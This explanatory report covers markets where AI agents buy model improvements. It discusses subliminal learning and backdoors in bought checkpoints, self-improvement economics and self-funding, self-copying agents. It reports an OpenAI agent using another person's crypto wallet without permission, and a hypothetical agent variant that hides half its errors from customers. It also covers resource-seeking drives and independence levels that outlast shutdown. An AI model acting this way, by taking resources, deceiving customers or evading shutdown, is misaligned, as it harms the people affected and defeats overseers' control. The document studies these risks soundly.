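Sometimes delivered data contains no fault that a buyer could recognise. In 2025, researchers showed that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes the experiments, which have since appeared in *Nature*.

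The researchers first used an instruction or fine-tuning to make a "teacher" model favour owls. They had it continue lists of random-looking numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything else. Then they fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl.

A second experiment used teachers that gave malicious answers. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the rest were still more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. One critic, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suspected that the filtering had left some meaningful references in the data. Alex Cloud, one of the researchers, replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which trait they came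 from. The effect has also appeared with code and written-out reasoning instead of numbers.

A preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Even with a shared base, many traits did not pass. In the original tests on an open Qwen model, only the preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes passed.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the liking for owls.

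They tested this by cancelling the shift in the teacher while leaving the instruction in place, and the student then barely learned the trait. When they applied the shift without any instruction, the trait passed to the student. For four animals, including rabbits and giraffes, the shift didn't change the untrained model's preferences, and those preferences didn't pass to the student either. The explanation also accounts for why traits fail to pass between different models, since each model represents "owl" by a different direction.

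Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect also depends on how the student is trained. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of an adapter, and mostly disappeared when the standing instructions during the test differed from those in training. One student's answers named wolves 50% of the time with the original instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. They concluded that subliminal learning was too fragile to be a reliable channel.

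Newer results make the transfer look less fragile. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison but tuned the size of the training steps separately for each type of adapter. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one with all its weights trained. The trait could also reach fully trained students if they had far more data. Penalties that keep a model close to its original weights made the transfer stronger, though one might expect them to weaken it. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models, so using a different base lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

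A fondness for cats would do an invoice agent no harm, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that more consequential traits can pass in the same way:

| What the teacher did | What the student trained on | Result in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in French if the prompt contained a female name | Number lists | French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, 0% with male names |
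| Cheated at computer chess | Number lists | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training |
| Counted letters accurately | Answers to unrelated instructions | Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% |

In the first two cases, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. These contain more information than text alone, which is all a dataset buyer normally gets. But the student in the letter-counting case learned the skill from ordinary text. No student fully matched its teacher in any experiment.

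The invoice agent is exposed to this because adapters are the cheap way to fine-tune and many sellers will use a model to label their invoices. It should ask sellers which model they used and prefer labels from people or from a model with a different base. Reading or filtering the labels won't help. After training, it should compare the new model with the old one on tasks unrelated to invoices, using the same instructions as in everyday work. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes another check, which identifies such traits from the adapter's weights without access to the training data. A buyer could also use it on a purchased adapter.

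### Where a checkpoint comes from

A checkpoint's ancestry affects whether the seller may sell it, whether the buyer can merge it without first aligning the weights, and which known flaws it may have inherited. It also determines how easily traits could pass between the checkpoint and the buyer's model. Sellers may misstate the ancestry or not know it.

Lineage checks compare how models respond to the same prompts, because a fine-tuned model keeps much of its ancestor's behavior. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) applied this to more than 600 models. The test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compares the decisions that answers imply, not their wording, because wording can change while the meaning stays the same. It caught 87.8% of related pairs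 and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. A model may have several ancestors, so *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of likely ones.

These tests need no access to the weights, so a buyer can run them before paying. Suppose 50 of 1,000 checkpoints on a market secretly derive from a model whose licence forbids resale. At Stemma's rates, the buyer would catch about 44 of them and wrongly suspect about ten of the others. Nearly one alarm in five would be false, so an alarm justifies asking the seller for its training records but doesn't prove a violation. To catch a violation, the buyer also needs to have the right ancestor among the models it suspects.

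### Hidden tests and planted behaviour

To see whether a checkpoint performs as promised, the buyer needs a hidden test set of questions and answers that the seller has never seen. Recent invoices work well here too. The buyer should replace the test items after a few uses, because a seller that learns its scores can adjust its model to the test.

The seller may refuse to release the weights before the sale, and the buyer may not want to trust a broker. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a seller prove how well a fixed checkpoint scores on inputs that an auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model and an input of 512 tokens, the main proving work took 131 seconds. At $2 an hour, proofs for the 3,600 invoices needed to tell a 2.8% error rate from a 4% one would cost about $262, which is affordable for a checkpoint worth $3,600 to the agent. However, the proof covers the measure used in training,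 which may not exactly track the number of wrong invoices.

Neither kind of test offers much protection against a backdoor. Suppose a checkpoint processes 3,600 ordinary invoices without altering a bank account number. By a standard statistical rule, the agent can be 95% confident that the checkpoint would alter the number in fewer than 3 ÷ 3,600, or 0.083%, of similar invoices. At 100,000 invoices a month, that could still mean up to 83 altered account numbers. The rule also assumes that future invoices resemble the tested ones, but someone who planted a backdoor can choose a trigger that never occurs in normal business and send it later.

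Testers can search for triggers by trying unusual inputs, but there are far too many possible phrases to try them all. They can estimate their success rate by planting harmless backdoors in copies of a model and counting how many they find, though the estimate will be too high if real attackers hide theirs better. More training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, as it did for Souly and colleagues, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that the backdoor is gone. The agent therefore also needs safeguards that don't depend on the model, such as ordinary software that compares every account number with the supplier's last invoice, and a review before new weights go into use.

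### When a test is worth its price

A test pays for itself if

p × c × L > T

where *p* is the share of goods that are faulty, *c* the share of those that the test catches, *L* the loss from one faulty purchase and *T* the price of the test. Suppose that 5% of checkpoints would each cause a $10,000 loss, and that a $100 test catches 80% of them. The test saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $400 in expected loss, so it is worth buying. It would stop being worth $100 if fewer than 1.25% of checkpoints were faulty.

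False alarms reduce the benefit. If the invoice agent would gain $1,450 from a sound checkpoint and the test wrongly rejects 1% of sound checkpoints, false alarms cost the agent about $14 on average. A false alarm rate of about 22% would eliminate the remaining $300.

A second test is harder to justify because only about 1% of the checkpoints that pass the first are faulty. If it also cost $100 and caught 80% of those, it would save about $83 per checkpoint on average, which is less than its price. It would save even less if it tended to miss the same faults as the first. For example, two accuracy tests would both tend to miss a backdoor.

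The agent should also lower its offer to account for the remaining risk. Its ceiling for the specialised checkpoint was $2,900, assuming the checkpoint was sound. An untested one carries an expected loss of $500, which lowers the ceiling to $2,400. With the test, the ceiling is about $2,700 after allowing for the test's price and the faults it misses.

This depends on whose losses the agent counts. The agent keeps $600 a month. If it could lose only that much and customers bore the rest of the $10,000, the test would save the agent only $24, so it would skip the test. The principal should therefore set *L* to the full damage, including damage to other people, rather than let the agent choose the figure.

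## Estimating whether bought improvements pay for further ones

Suppose the $1,450 checkpoint is sound and makes the invoice agent 1.2 points more accurate. It would save the agent $600 a month, or $3,600 over the six months it stays useful. The agent could spend that money on another improvement, which may bring in enough to buy a third. How long this can continue depends on what each further improvement adds and costs.

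### The reinvestment ratio

A simple measure for a single agent is the reinvestment ratio, the extra income an improvement brings over its useful life divided by its cost. A purchase pays for itself only if the ratio is above 1. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), called the broader question "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much an AI gains by using its abilities and computing power to improve itself.

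Suppose, again with invented figures, that three checkpoints are on sale for $1,450 each, the price that an even split gave earlier. The first fixes the most common errors, so the others have less to add:

| Purchase | Points added | Error rate afterwards | Extra income over six months | Reinvestment ratio | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 2.8% | $3,600 | 2.48 | $2,150 |
| Second | 0.6 | 2.2% | $1,800 | 1.24 | $350 |
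| Third | 0.3 | 1.9% | $900 | 0.62 | −$550 |

The agent should buy two checkpoints and stop. It has to judge each purchase separately, because the average ratio for all three is 1.45 even though the third loses money. Testing costs count too, and a $100 test of each checkpoint would lower the second checkpoint's ratio to 1.16.

If the agent starts with no savings, it needs three months to afford the first checkpoint. That purchase doubles its monthly surplus to $1,200, so it can afford the second after one more month. Its surplus then reaches $1,500 and stops rising, because nothing else on offer is worth the price. To keep this advantage, it must replace both checkpoints every six months. At the same prices, that costs about $483 a month and leaves it with about $1,017, which is still well above the original $600.

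### What could keep the ratio above 1

The third checkpoint would pay for itself if the agent had more customers. It prevents 300 errors a month at the agent's present volume and would break even at about 161,000 invoices a month. Better accuracy might attract those customers or let the agent enter a market where errors cost more. If each error cost $1 instead of $0.50, the third checkpoint would be worth $1,800. But every market limits how much an agent can gain from accuracy. In its present one, the agent can't gain more than $12,000 over six months, whatever it buys.

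Cheaper improvements would also help. The third checkpoint is worth buying at any price below $900, and its seller can afford to sell a copy for less than that.

The agent could also get better at improving itself, for example by learning to pick better training data, so that each improvement costs less than the one before. A checkpoint that reads invoices better probably won't help it choose data. But if costs did halve each time along with the gains, the ratio would stay at 2.48. The total gain would still never exceed 2.4 points (1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 and so on), so a ratio that stays above 1 doesn't guarantee that income will grow without limit.

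*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI evaluation group METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a single task, so it is only a hint that an agent's ratio may fall below 1 sooner than its early successes suggest.

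### The same question for the whole industry

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress as a whole would reach self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute.

Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much compute to train an AI model to a given level. More efficient algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help researchers improve the algorithms further. An elasticity measures the strength of each step as the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another.

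Suppose, with invented figures, that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and that a 1% gain in model capability speeds up research by 0.6%. Over one pass through the loop, a 1% gain in efficiency then speeds up research by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3%. The elasticities multiply because the effect passes through both steps, so one weak step weakens the whole loop.

Existing algorithms also affect research directly. Old ideas can help people find new ones, but the easiest ideas may already be gone. Suppose the net effect is 0.5% faster research for every 1% of efficiency. Effects that take separate routes add up, so the total is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The general condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

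s + c × r > 1

where *s* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on research, *c* the effect of algorithms on capability and *r* the effect of capability on research.

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured relative to what already exists. If algorithms are 1% better but improvements arrive only 0.8% faster, each month's improvements are a smaller share of the existing total, and the growth rate falls. If improvements arrive 1.2% faster, the growth rate rises, which speeds up research again. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, researchers have found a direct effect well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research effort.

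Income adds further channels. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for training compute and data, and these make the next models more capable. It also pays for compute to run experiments and AI researchers. Suppose that 1% more capability raises income by 0.5%, that 1% more training compute and 1% more data raise capability by 0.5% and 0.1%, and that 1% more research compute speeds up research by 0.4%. If spending on compute and data grows in line with income, the three channels are:

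| Channel (invented figures) | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms make AI more capable, which speeds up research | 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 0.6 |
| Income buys training compute and data | 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.1) | 0.3 |
| Income buys compute for research | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 0.2 |
| Total | | 1.1 |

The channels that run through research are divided by 1 − *s* because discoveries lead to other discoveries. The loop through algorithms alone is below 1, but the purchases of compute and data raise the total above 1.

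Income in this model can mean a country's economic output or one AI company's revenue. Companies already use revenue to buy chips and data, so these channels exist, but nobody knows how strong they are. Cunningham and colleagues haven't yet estimated the condition with income included, and they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one through algorithms.

### Is the industry past the threshold?

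For their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues leave out income and rewrite the condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research staff and compute for experiments have also roughly tripled. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does the same. The condition then becomes

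1 × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

so one more point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would meet the condition.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the industry is by looking back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop was not yet self-sustaining. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and engineers' labour is only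 one input to research.

The average may hide a recent rise, though. At 15% a point, nine points are enough for a fourfold gain, so the loop had already reached the threshold if nearly all of the gain came with the last nine. Other evidence suggests the effect is growing. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

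The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the estimated 9% exceeds it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than assumed. If it grows fivefold a year while efficiency only triples, the threshold rises to about 23%. Based on the calibration, the loop was probably still too weak for the models covered, up to Opus 4.8, but the margin is smaller than the uncertainty.

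Crossing the threshold might also speed up growth only temporarily. If training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient, the total compute needed can never fall by more than half. Some new algorithms bring their full benefit only in larger training runs, so progress could stall without more chips. Public opposition can also limit the number of chips available, and at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

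The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, but improve much more slowly at other work. In that case the invoice agent could wait a long time for a better checkpoint while research on algorithms advanced quickly.

### Why more money may only quicken the pace

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold by asking whether a small advance leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next round of development:

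R = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much an advance could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder the advance makes further progress.

Suppose an advance could make research 10% more productive, but only 60% of that gain is realized, and further progress becomes 8% harder. Then R = 0.6 × 10 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and the effect shrinks each round. If better testing and integration raised the realized share to 90%, R would be about 1.13 and the effect would grow. An AI company could therefore raise R above 1 without a more capable model, by making better use of what its models produce.

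In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more money or compute speeds up progress but doesn't change R, because the company also uses up the easy discoveries faster. This version treats the budget as set from outside, which fits a one-off grant. Cunningham and colleagues' income channels can push the total above 1 because their budget grows when AI becomes more capable, as it would for an agent that spends its own earnings.

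Delay also limits the loop. If τ is the time an advance takes to come back as better research, an advantage can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ a year, however large the budget. With R at 1.2 and a delay of six months, the advantage would take at least 1.9 years to double. Feedback still helps below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, it shortens the time to a chosen milestone from 24 years to about 21, even though R never reaches 1. These examples use assumed values, since nobody has yet measured *a*, χ or σ.

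### What the two measures leave out

The reinvestment ratio can be high when the industry condition is not met, and low when it is. Suppose a thousand agents buy the same checkpoint, each with a ratio of 2.48. They all earn more, but none has discovered anything, so the best available model is no better than before. Conversely, progress at the leading AI companies could be accelerating while the invoice agent, with the same customers as last year, finds nothing worth buying.

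The ratio leaves out how a purchase affects everyone else, including the seller, who may spend the money on research. It also doesn't show whether the improvement makes the agent better at improving itself. The industry condition covers that effect but leaves out profit. Research can accelerate while companies lose money, if investors keep funding them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, outside investment still covers most of the leading AI companies' spending.

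The industry condition also doesn't cover individual sales. If agents can't inspect datasets and spend their earnings on worthless ones, the link from income to useful data is weak. The model can represent this only as a low elasticity, without explaining the cause. Better inspection and testing could strengthen the loop even if nobody's income rises.

### Does trade spread the gains?

Trade can also make a loop self-sustaining when no participant could sustain one alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, so their own advances fade. If each also gets 0.4 of the other's advance, equal advances at both become 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as large in the next round. Burtsev proves this for any number of participants. In his illustrative scenarios, laboratories that share a lot take 2.8 years to get from one milestone to the next, compared with 6.1 years for those that share little.

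Whether AI systems would share that much was a central question in a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself until it was far ahead of everything else, a process he called "FOOM". He expected this to be fast, by which he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions.

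Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better tools, until it can take over most industries. He compared it to Douglas Engelbart's team, which built the first computer mouse and early versions of hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart deliberately used each tool to develop the next, but his team never became extraordinarily productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Firms that need one another's inputs also share in one another's success, because a successful firm has to pay its suppliers. Common standards and leaked information also help other firms keep up.

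Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had been too weak. He compared the tools to bonds that paid too little interest for Engelbart to buy many more. In the terms used here, the reinvestment ratio was too low.

He also argued that an AI would have trouble selling what it had learned. Two AIs with different designs represent the same apple in different ways, so neither can use the other's knowledge directly. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can adapt that change for another system. Its improvements, and the further improvements they make possible, would therefore mostly stay with it. He added that even if AIs learned to trade such things, humans would be left out, because nobody can install an upgrade in a biological brain.

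Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards, since developers who share improvements usually beat those who start from scratch. He thought AI would progress mainly by accumulating "content", meaning many small, separable pieces of knowledge. One project could pull far ahead only if a few deep insights into AI design mattered more. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it only about a million times, which he considered nowhere near enough. He expected AIs to respect human property rights because they would need the same institutions to keep peace among themselves.

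Later developments support parts of both arguments. Many models now share a base and a common format, as Hanson expected, and developers publish adapters for them. Agents with completely different designs can also sell each other answers in plain language without exchanging weights. But an adapter fits only one base model, and in the tests described earlier, public adapters helped barely more than random numbers. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suggests that people rarely combine language models partly because most were trained on nearly the same text, so each has little to add to the others. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that cheap computing makes it easier to share raw data and repeat the learning. That is still often true, and it favours trade in datasets over trade in checkpoints.

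Trade can spread only what owners are willing to sell. The owner of an invoice checkpoint loses little by selling it to an agent in another industry, but an AI that had found a better way to improve itself would have good reason to keep it, since every sale would help a rival catch up. Buyers also need time to find, test and merge what they buy. If the seller improved its own system every day and each purchase took buyers a month, the buyers would fall further behind even if everything were for sale. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore needs an AI whose own improvements are large and quick, and the industry estimates don't yet show such a loop.

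Yudkowsky also considered an AI that finds work with almost unlimited demand, so it can rent huge amounts of computing power and use only half of it to earn the rent. He thought this might push an AI that was already slowly improving itself past the threshold, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction. In Burtsev's simplest model, extra compute can't do this. The disagreement is about whether each improvement leads to more further improvements when the AI has more computing power to apply it with. Burtsev allows that compute can have this effect in practice, so the effect needs to be measured.

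### How sellers and rivals change the result

A seller's price determines how much of the gain a buyer has left to reinvest. The first checkpoint has a ratio of 2.48 at $1,450, but only 1.80 at the posted price of $2,000. At $2,900, the most the agent would pay, the ratio is 1.24, and the agent does no better than it would by training on datasets A and B. If the seller charged half of each checkpoint's value, the ratio would be 2 for all three, and the agent would buy even the third one, for $450.

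High prices don't necessarily stop the loop, because a seller can reinvest the money in new data or research. If the seller's principal takes the profit instead, that money no longer pays for improvements. High prices therefore shift the decision about whether to spend the money on improvements from buyers to sellers. They may also make sellers richer than everyone else, though trade was associated with a more even spread of wealth in the simulated Diagon market.

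Rivals can take the gain away even when the checkpoint's price is low, as in the earlier example of dataset A. If they buy the same checkpoint and the going price falls by 0.6 cents an invoice, the agent loses the $600 a month that the checkpoint saves it. The purchase still has a ratio of 2.48, because without it the surplus would be zero. But with the checkpoint's cost spread over six months, the agent keeps only about $358 a month, so it has less to reinvest than before.

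Compute is limited, so rivals that buy it also raise the cost of the next improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues apply their model to a single company, they assume that its purchases hardly affect the price of chips and data. That is reasonable for one invoice agent, but not for thousands of agents that all reinvest at once. If their demand doubled the price of a GPU-hour from $2 to $4, fine-tuning would cost $600 instead of $300. Dataset B would then be worth nothing to an agent that already had A, and the agent's running costs would rise by more than its entire surplus.

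## Agents that earn money to run and improve themselves

The invoice agent has a principal who can cover its costs in a month when it earns too little. Some developers have tried to build agents that don't need this support. Such an agent holds its own money, pays for its own servers and model calls, and stops when the money runs out. If it also spent its surplus on becoming better at earning, it could keep improving without anyone approving the purchases.

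Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for an agent to pay its own way as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the income the agent can expect over some period. The costs on the right are model calls, outside tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. The invoice agent would pass even with its payments for errors included, since it takes in $5,000 a month and spends $4,400. Qu and colleagues treat this as the second of four levels of independence:

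| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses tools, but somebody else pays | Ending the program or cancelling its accounts |
| 2 | Controls its own money and covers its costs | Shutting down the machine it runs on, however much money it has |
| 3 | Starts copies on other machines faster than anyone shuts them down | Shutting down copies faster than new ones start |
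| 4 | Also changes its code and strategy when countermeasures appear | Probably no single company or authority |

### How an automaton pays its way

Conway Research's *Automaton* is open-source software that aims for the top of this scale. Its repository on GitHub advertises the first AI that can earn its own existence, replicate and evolve without a human. It works as follows:

1. The creator gives the agent a name and a starting instruction. The software creates a cryptocurrency wallet and gets access to Conway Cloud, a service that rents out servers and language models.
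2. The agent runs in a loop. A language model receives the agent's balance and history, chooses an action and sees the result. It can write programs, host websites, register domain names and send payments.
3. The agent pays for its server and model calls in digital dollars, which it is supposed to earn by selling something.
4. If its balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. If the balance becomes critical, it makes very few model calls and looks for any source of income. At zero, it stops.
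5. The agent can edit its own code and install new tools while it runs. The software logs each change for the creator and limits how fast changes can happen.
6. A successful agent can rent another server, put money in a new wallet and write the starting instruction for a copy, which then has to support itself.

The agent also has three written rules, which it can't edit and which every copy inherits. It must never do harm, even if it would otherwise run out of money. It must earn its income through honest work. It must not deceive anyone, although it may hide its reasoning and strategy from strangers.

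Editing the code changes the software around the language model but not the model's weights, so an automaton improves mainly by writing better tools or renting a better model. Losing income can also make an agent less capable. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent earns $33 a day with a model that costs $30 a day, but only $2 a day with one that costs $3. A few bad days could push it onto the cheaper model, where it would lose $1 a day and never earn enough to switch back.

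### Who has paid so far

The project's creator, Sigil Wen, said in February 2026 that thousands of automatons were running (TBPN Digest, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0*, 2026). His evidence was that they kept checking GitHub for new versions, which doesn't show that they earned anything. He also said that he loaded $1,000 of server credit at a time, the agents used it up within minutes, and he had maxed out his personal credit cards. He was therefore paying for at least part of what they used.

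Wen wouldn't say which ways of earning money worked, because agents with a profitable strategy have no reason to advertise it. Human traders keep quiet for the same reason, but this secrecy leaves outsiders with nothing to check. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* noted that Conway Cloud had not yet proven itself at any meaningful scale.

The agents also depend on one company, Conway. OKX's unsigned post *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* points out that anyone can copy the agents' code, but Conway runs the servers, model access and payment system behind it as closed services. An agent with plenty of money would still stop if Conway cut it off, unless it had found another host.

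### Spore.fun

Spore.fun is better documented, because Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months, examined its blockchain transactions and interviewed its developers for *Spore in the Wild*. Spore.fun was launched in December 2024 by the team behind Phala Network, which provides sealed hardware for running programs. Each agent issues a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency token whose price depends mostly on attention, and promotes it on the social network X. The proceeds are meant to pay for the agent's computing.

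An agent whose token reaches a market value of $500,000 may produce offspring, with random changes to settings such as how often they post. An agent that misses the target within a set time, such as 14 days, is supposed to delete itself. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

That sum would pay for a lot of computing, so the original agent may well have reached the second level for a time. But the money came from speculation on its token, and the market for meme coins soon cooled. Hu and Rong don't report what the agent spent.

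The descendants' biggest problem was automated traders that bought up new tokens at launch, which drove away other buyers. The developers wrote a defence that spread each launch over seven candidate tokens, and later one that launched tokens in random stages and dropped any that attracted suspicious buying. These changes probably did more for the agents' income than anything else in the record, but the agents didn't make or buy them. All the agents used the same language model throughout.

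### What the logs record

Several agents, or the people who run them, have published accounts of their finances. These are anecdotes. Each covers a single agent, nobody has audited the figures, and most of the authors ask readers for money.

*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, gives the clearest figures. The agent it describes had a budget of $30 a day, mostly for model calls. It earned the $50 in the second week by building a bot for a client. Two publishing platforms then closed its accounts, a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and another brought no work. To break even, it would have needed about 47 $50 jobs, or one every 40 hours. With only the $50 it earned, its costs would have had to fall by 98%, which cheaper models alone wouldn't have achieved.

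In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis describes an automaton named Fortune Cat after more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. Fortune Cat had $7.61 left and had started 371 other agents, none of which was still running. Many were short-lived helpers for single tasks, but some stopped because they ran out of credit. Tiphis recommends several ways to earn money but doesn't report how much any of them brought in.

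Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a company that an AI runs with $100 and a target of earning $10,000 in 60 days. The company sells a $39 guide to running such an agent and would have to sell 257 copies to reach the target. It had earned nothing after two days, which is too short a time to mean much. The AI had found a similar AI-run business whose website still showed no revenue after about 200 days.

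Like the Spore.fun agents, these three rely mostly on their novelty to make money. They sell guides, sell essays about being an AI, or ask for tips. That market could shrink as such agents become common. Qu and colleagues mention an agent with a more ordinary business. It published over 2,000 blog posts and reportedly earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post before costs.

### Has income bought an improvement that raised income?

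None of these cases shows a reinvestment ratio above 1. Measuring the ratio would require records of an agent's income, the price of an improvement it bought, and the extra income that followed. Wen gives no income figures, Spore.fun's developers supplied the improvements themselves, and samiopenlife earned too little to buy any.

Agents can improve themselves when someone else pays. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that rewrote its own code and raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems. An agent that sold software repairs might earn more after such a gain. But a benchmark score doesn't measure the cost of all the trial versions or how many customers the agent could find, so it can't show whether the gain would pay for itself.

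### Would such an agent take more than it needs?

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, even if it didn't want money for its own sake, because money and computing power help with most goals. It would also have reason to protect itself, since an agent usually can't achieve its goal after someone shuts it down. Nick Bostrom later developed the argument.

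COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* argues that Automaton makes this worse by design. An agent that stops at a zero balance must get money to do anything else, and it is instructed to look for any source of income when honest work has failed. The rule against harm is meant to take priority, but the agent decides what counts as harm. COAI Research adds that current versions probably can't do serious damage.

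In at least one recorded case, an AI took funds to finish a task. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that an internal OpenAI model was working on a crypto trading app in June 2026 and needed tokens to test it. After failing to get free ones, the model used somebody's wallet without permission. The tokens came from a test network and had little real value.

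The model didn't have to pay for its own survival, so an ordinary task can be enough reason for an agent to acquire resources. But the model took what it needed for one test, and the report doesn't show it building up a reserve. The argument for unlimited acquisition is strongest when the goal has no end point, such as earning as much as possible. An agent that has to finish a job by Friday has little use for money after that. Even the invoice agent, whose goal is profit, would stop after buying two checkpoints because the third costs more than it brings in.

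### Selection for whatever earns

Agents that copy themselves could become dangerous even if none of them plans to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, argues that this could happen through evolution, because copies that earn more, avoid detection better or resist interference will replace the others. This requires only that copies differ, that they pass on their differences, and that some differences lead to more copies.

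Suppose the invoice agent may copy itself whenever it has saved $4,800. With a surplus of $600 a month, it needs eight months. A variant hides half its errors from customers, which saves $1,000 a month and raises its surplus to $1,600, so it needs three months. If each kind starts with one agent and every copy earns the same surplus as its parent, there will be 8 honest agents and 256 dishonest ones after two years. No one told the dishonest agents to cheat, and they may have started with the same instruction as the honest ones.

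Real growth would be slower, because the 256 agents would need 25.6 million invoices a month and customers who discovered the hidden errors would leave. Selection therefore favours cheating only where customers can't detect it or agents can find new customers faster than they lose old ones. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores safety separately from profit, because an agent can be very good at raising revenue while breaking rules on fairness or data use.

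Spore.fun selected agents by the value of their tokens, but it gives only weak support to the evolutionary argument. Token prices followed waves of excitement more than any traits the agents had inherited, and all the descendants were gone within months. Selection also requires agents to be copied faster than they stop running, and in Diagon, the simulated market described earlier, the researchers did the copying.

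Qu and colleagues expect early self-copying agents to share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer part of their surplus, because developers want to profit. A developer who controls a shared wallet can stop the copying by withdrawing the money. Developers don't have that control over copies with independent wallets, but those copies also earn them nothing, so fewer people have a reason to build them.

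### Goals after many changes

An agent that runs for years may replace its code, its language model and much of its memory. Its behaviour could change even if its original instruction stays the same. Each new model has tendencies from its own training, and purchased data can carry traits that the buyer doesn't notice.

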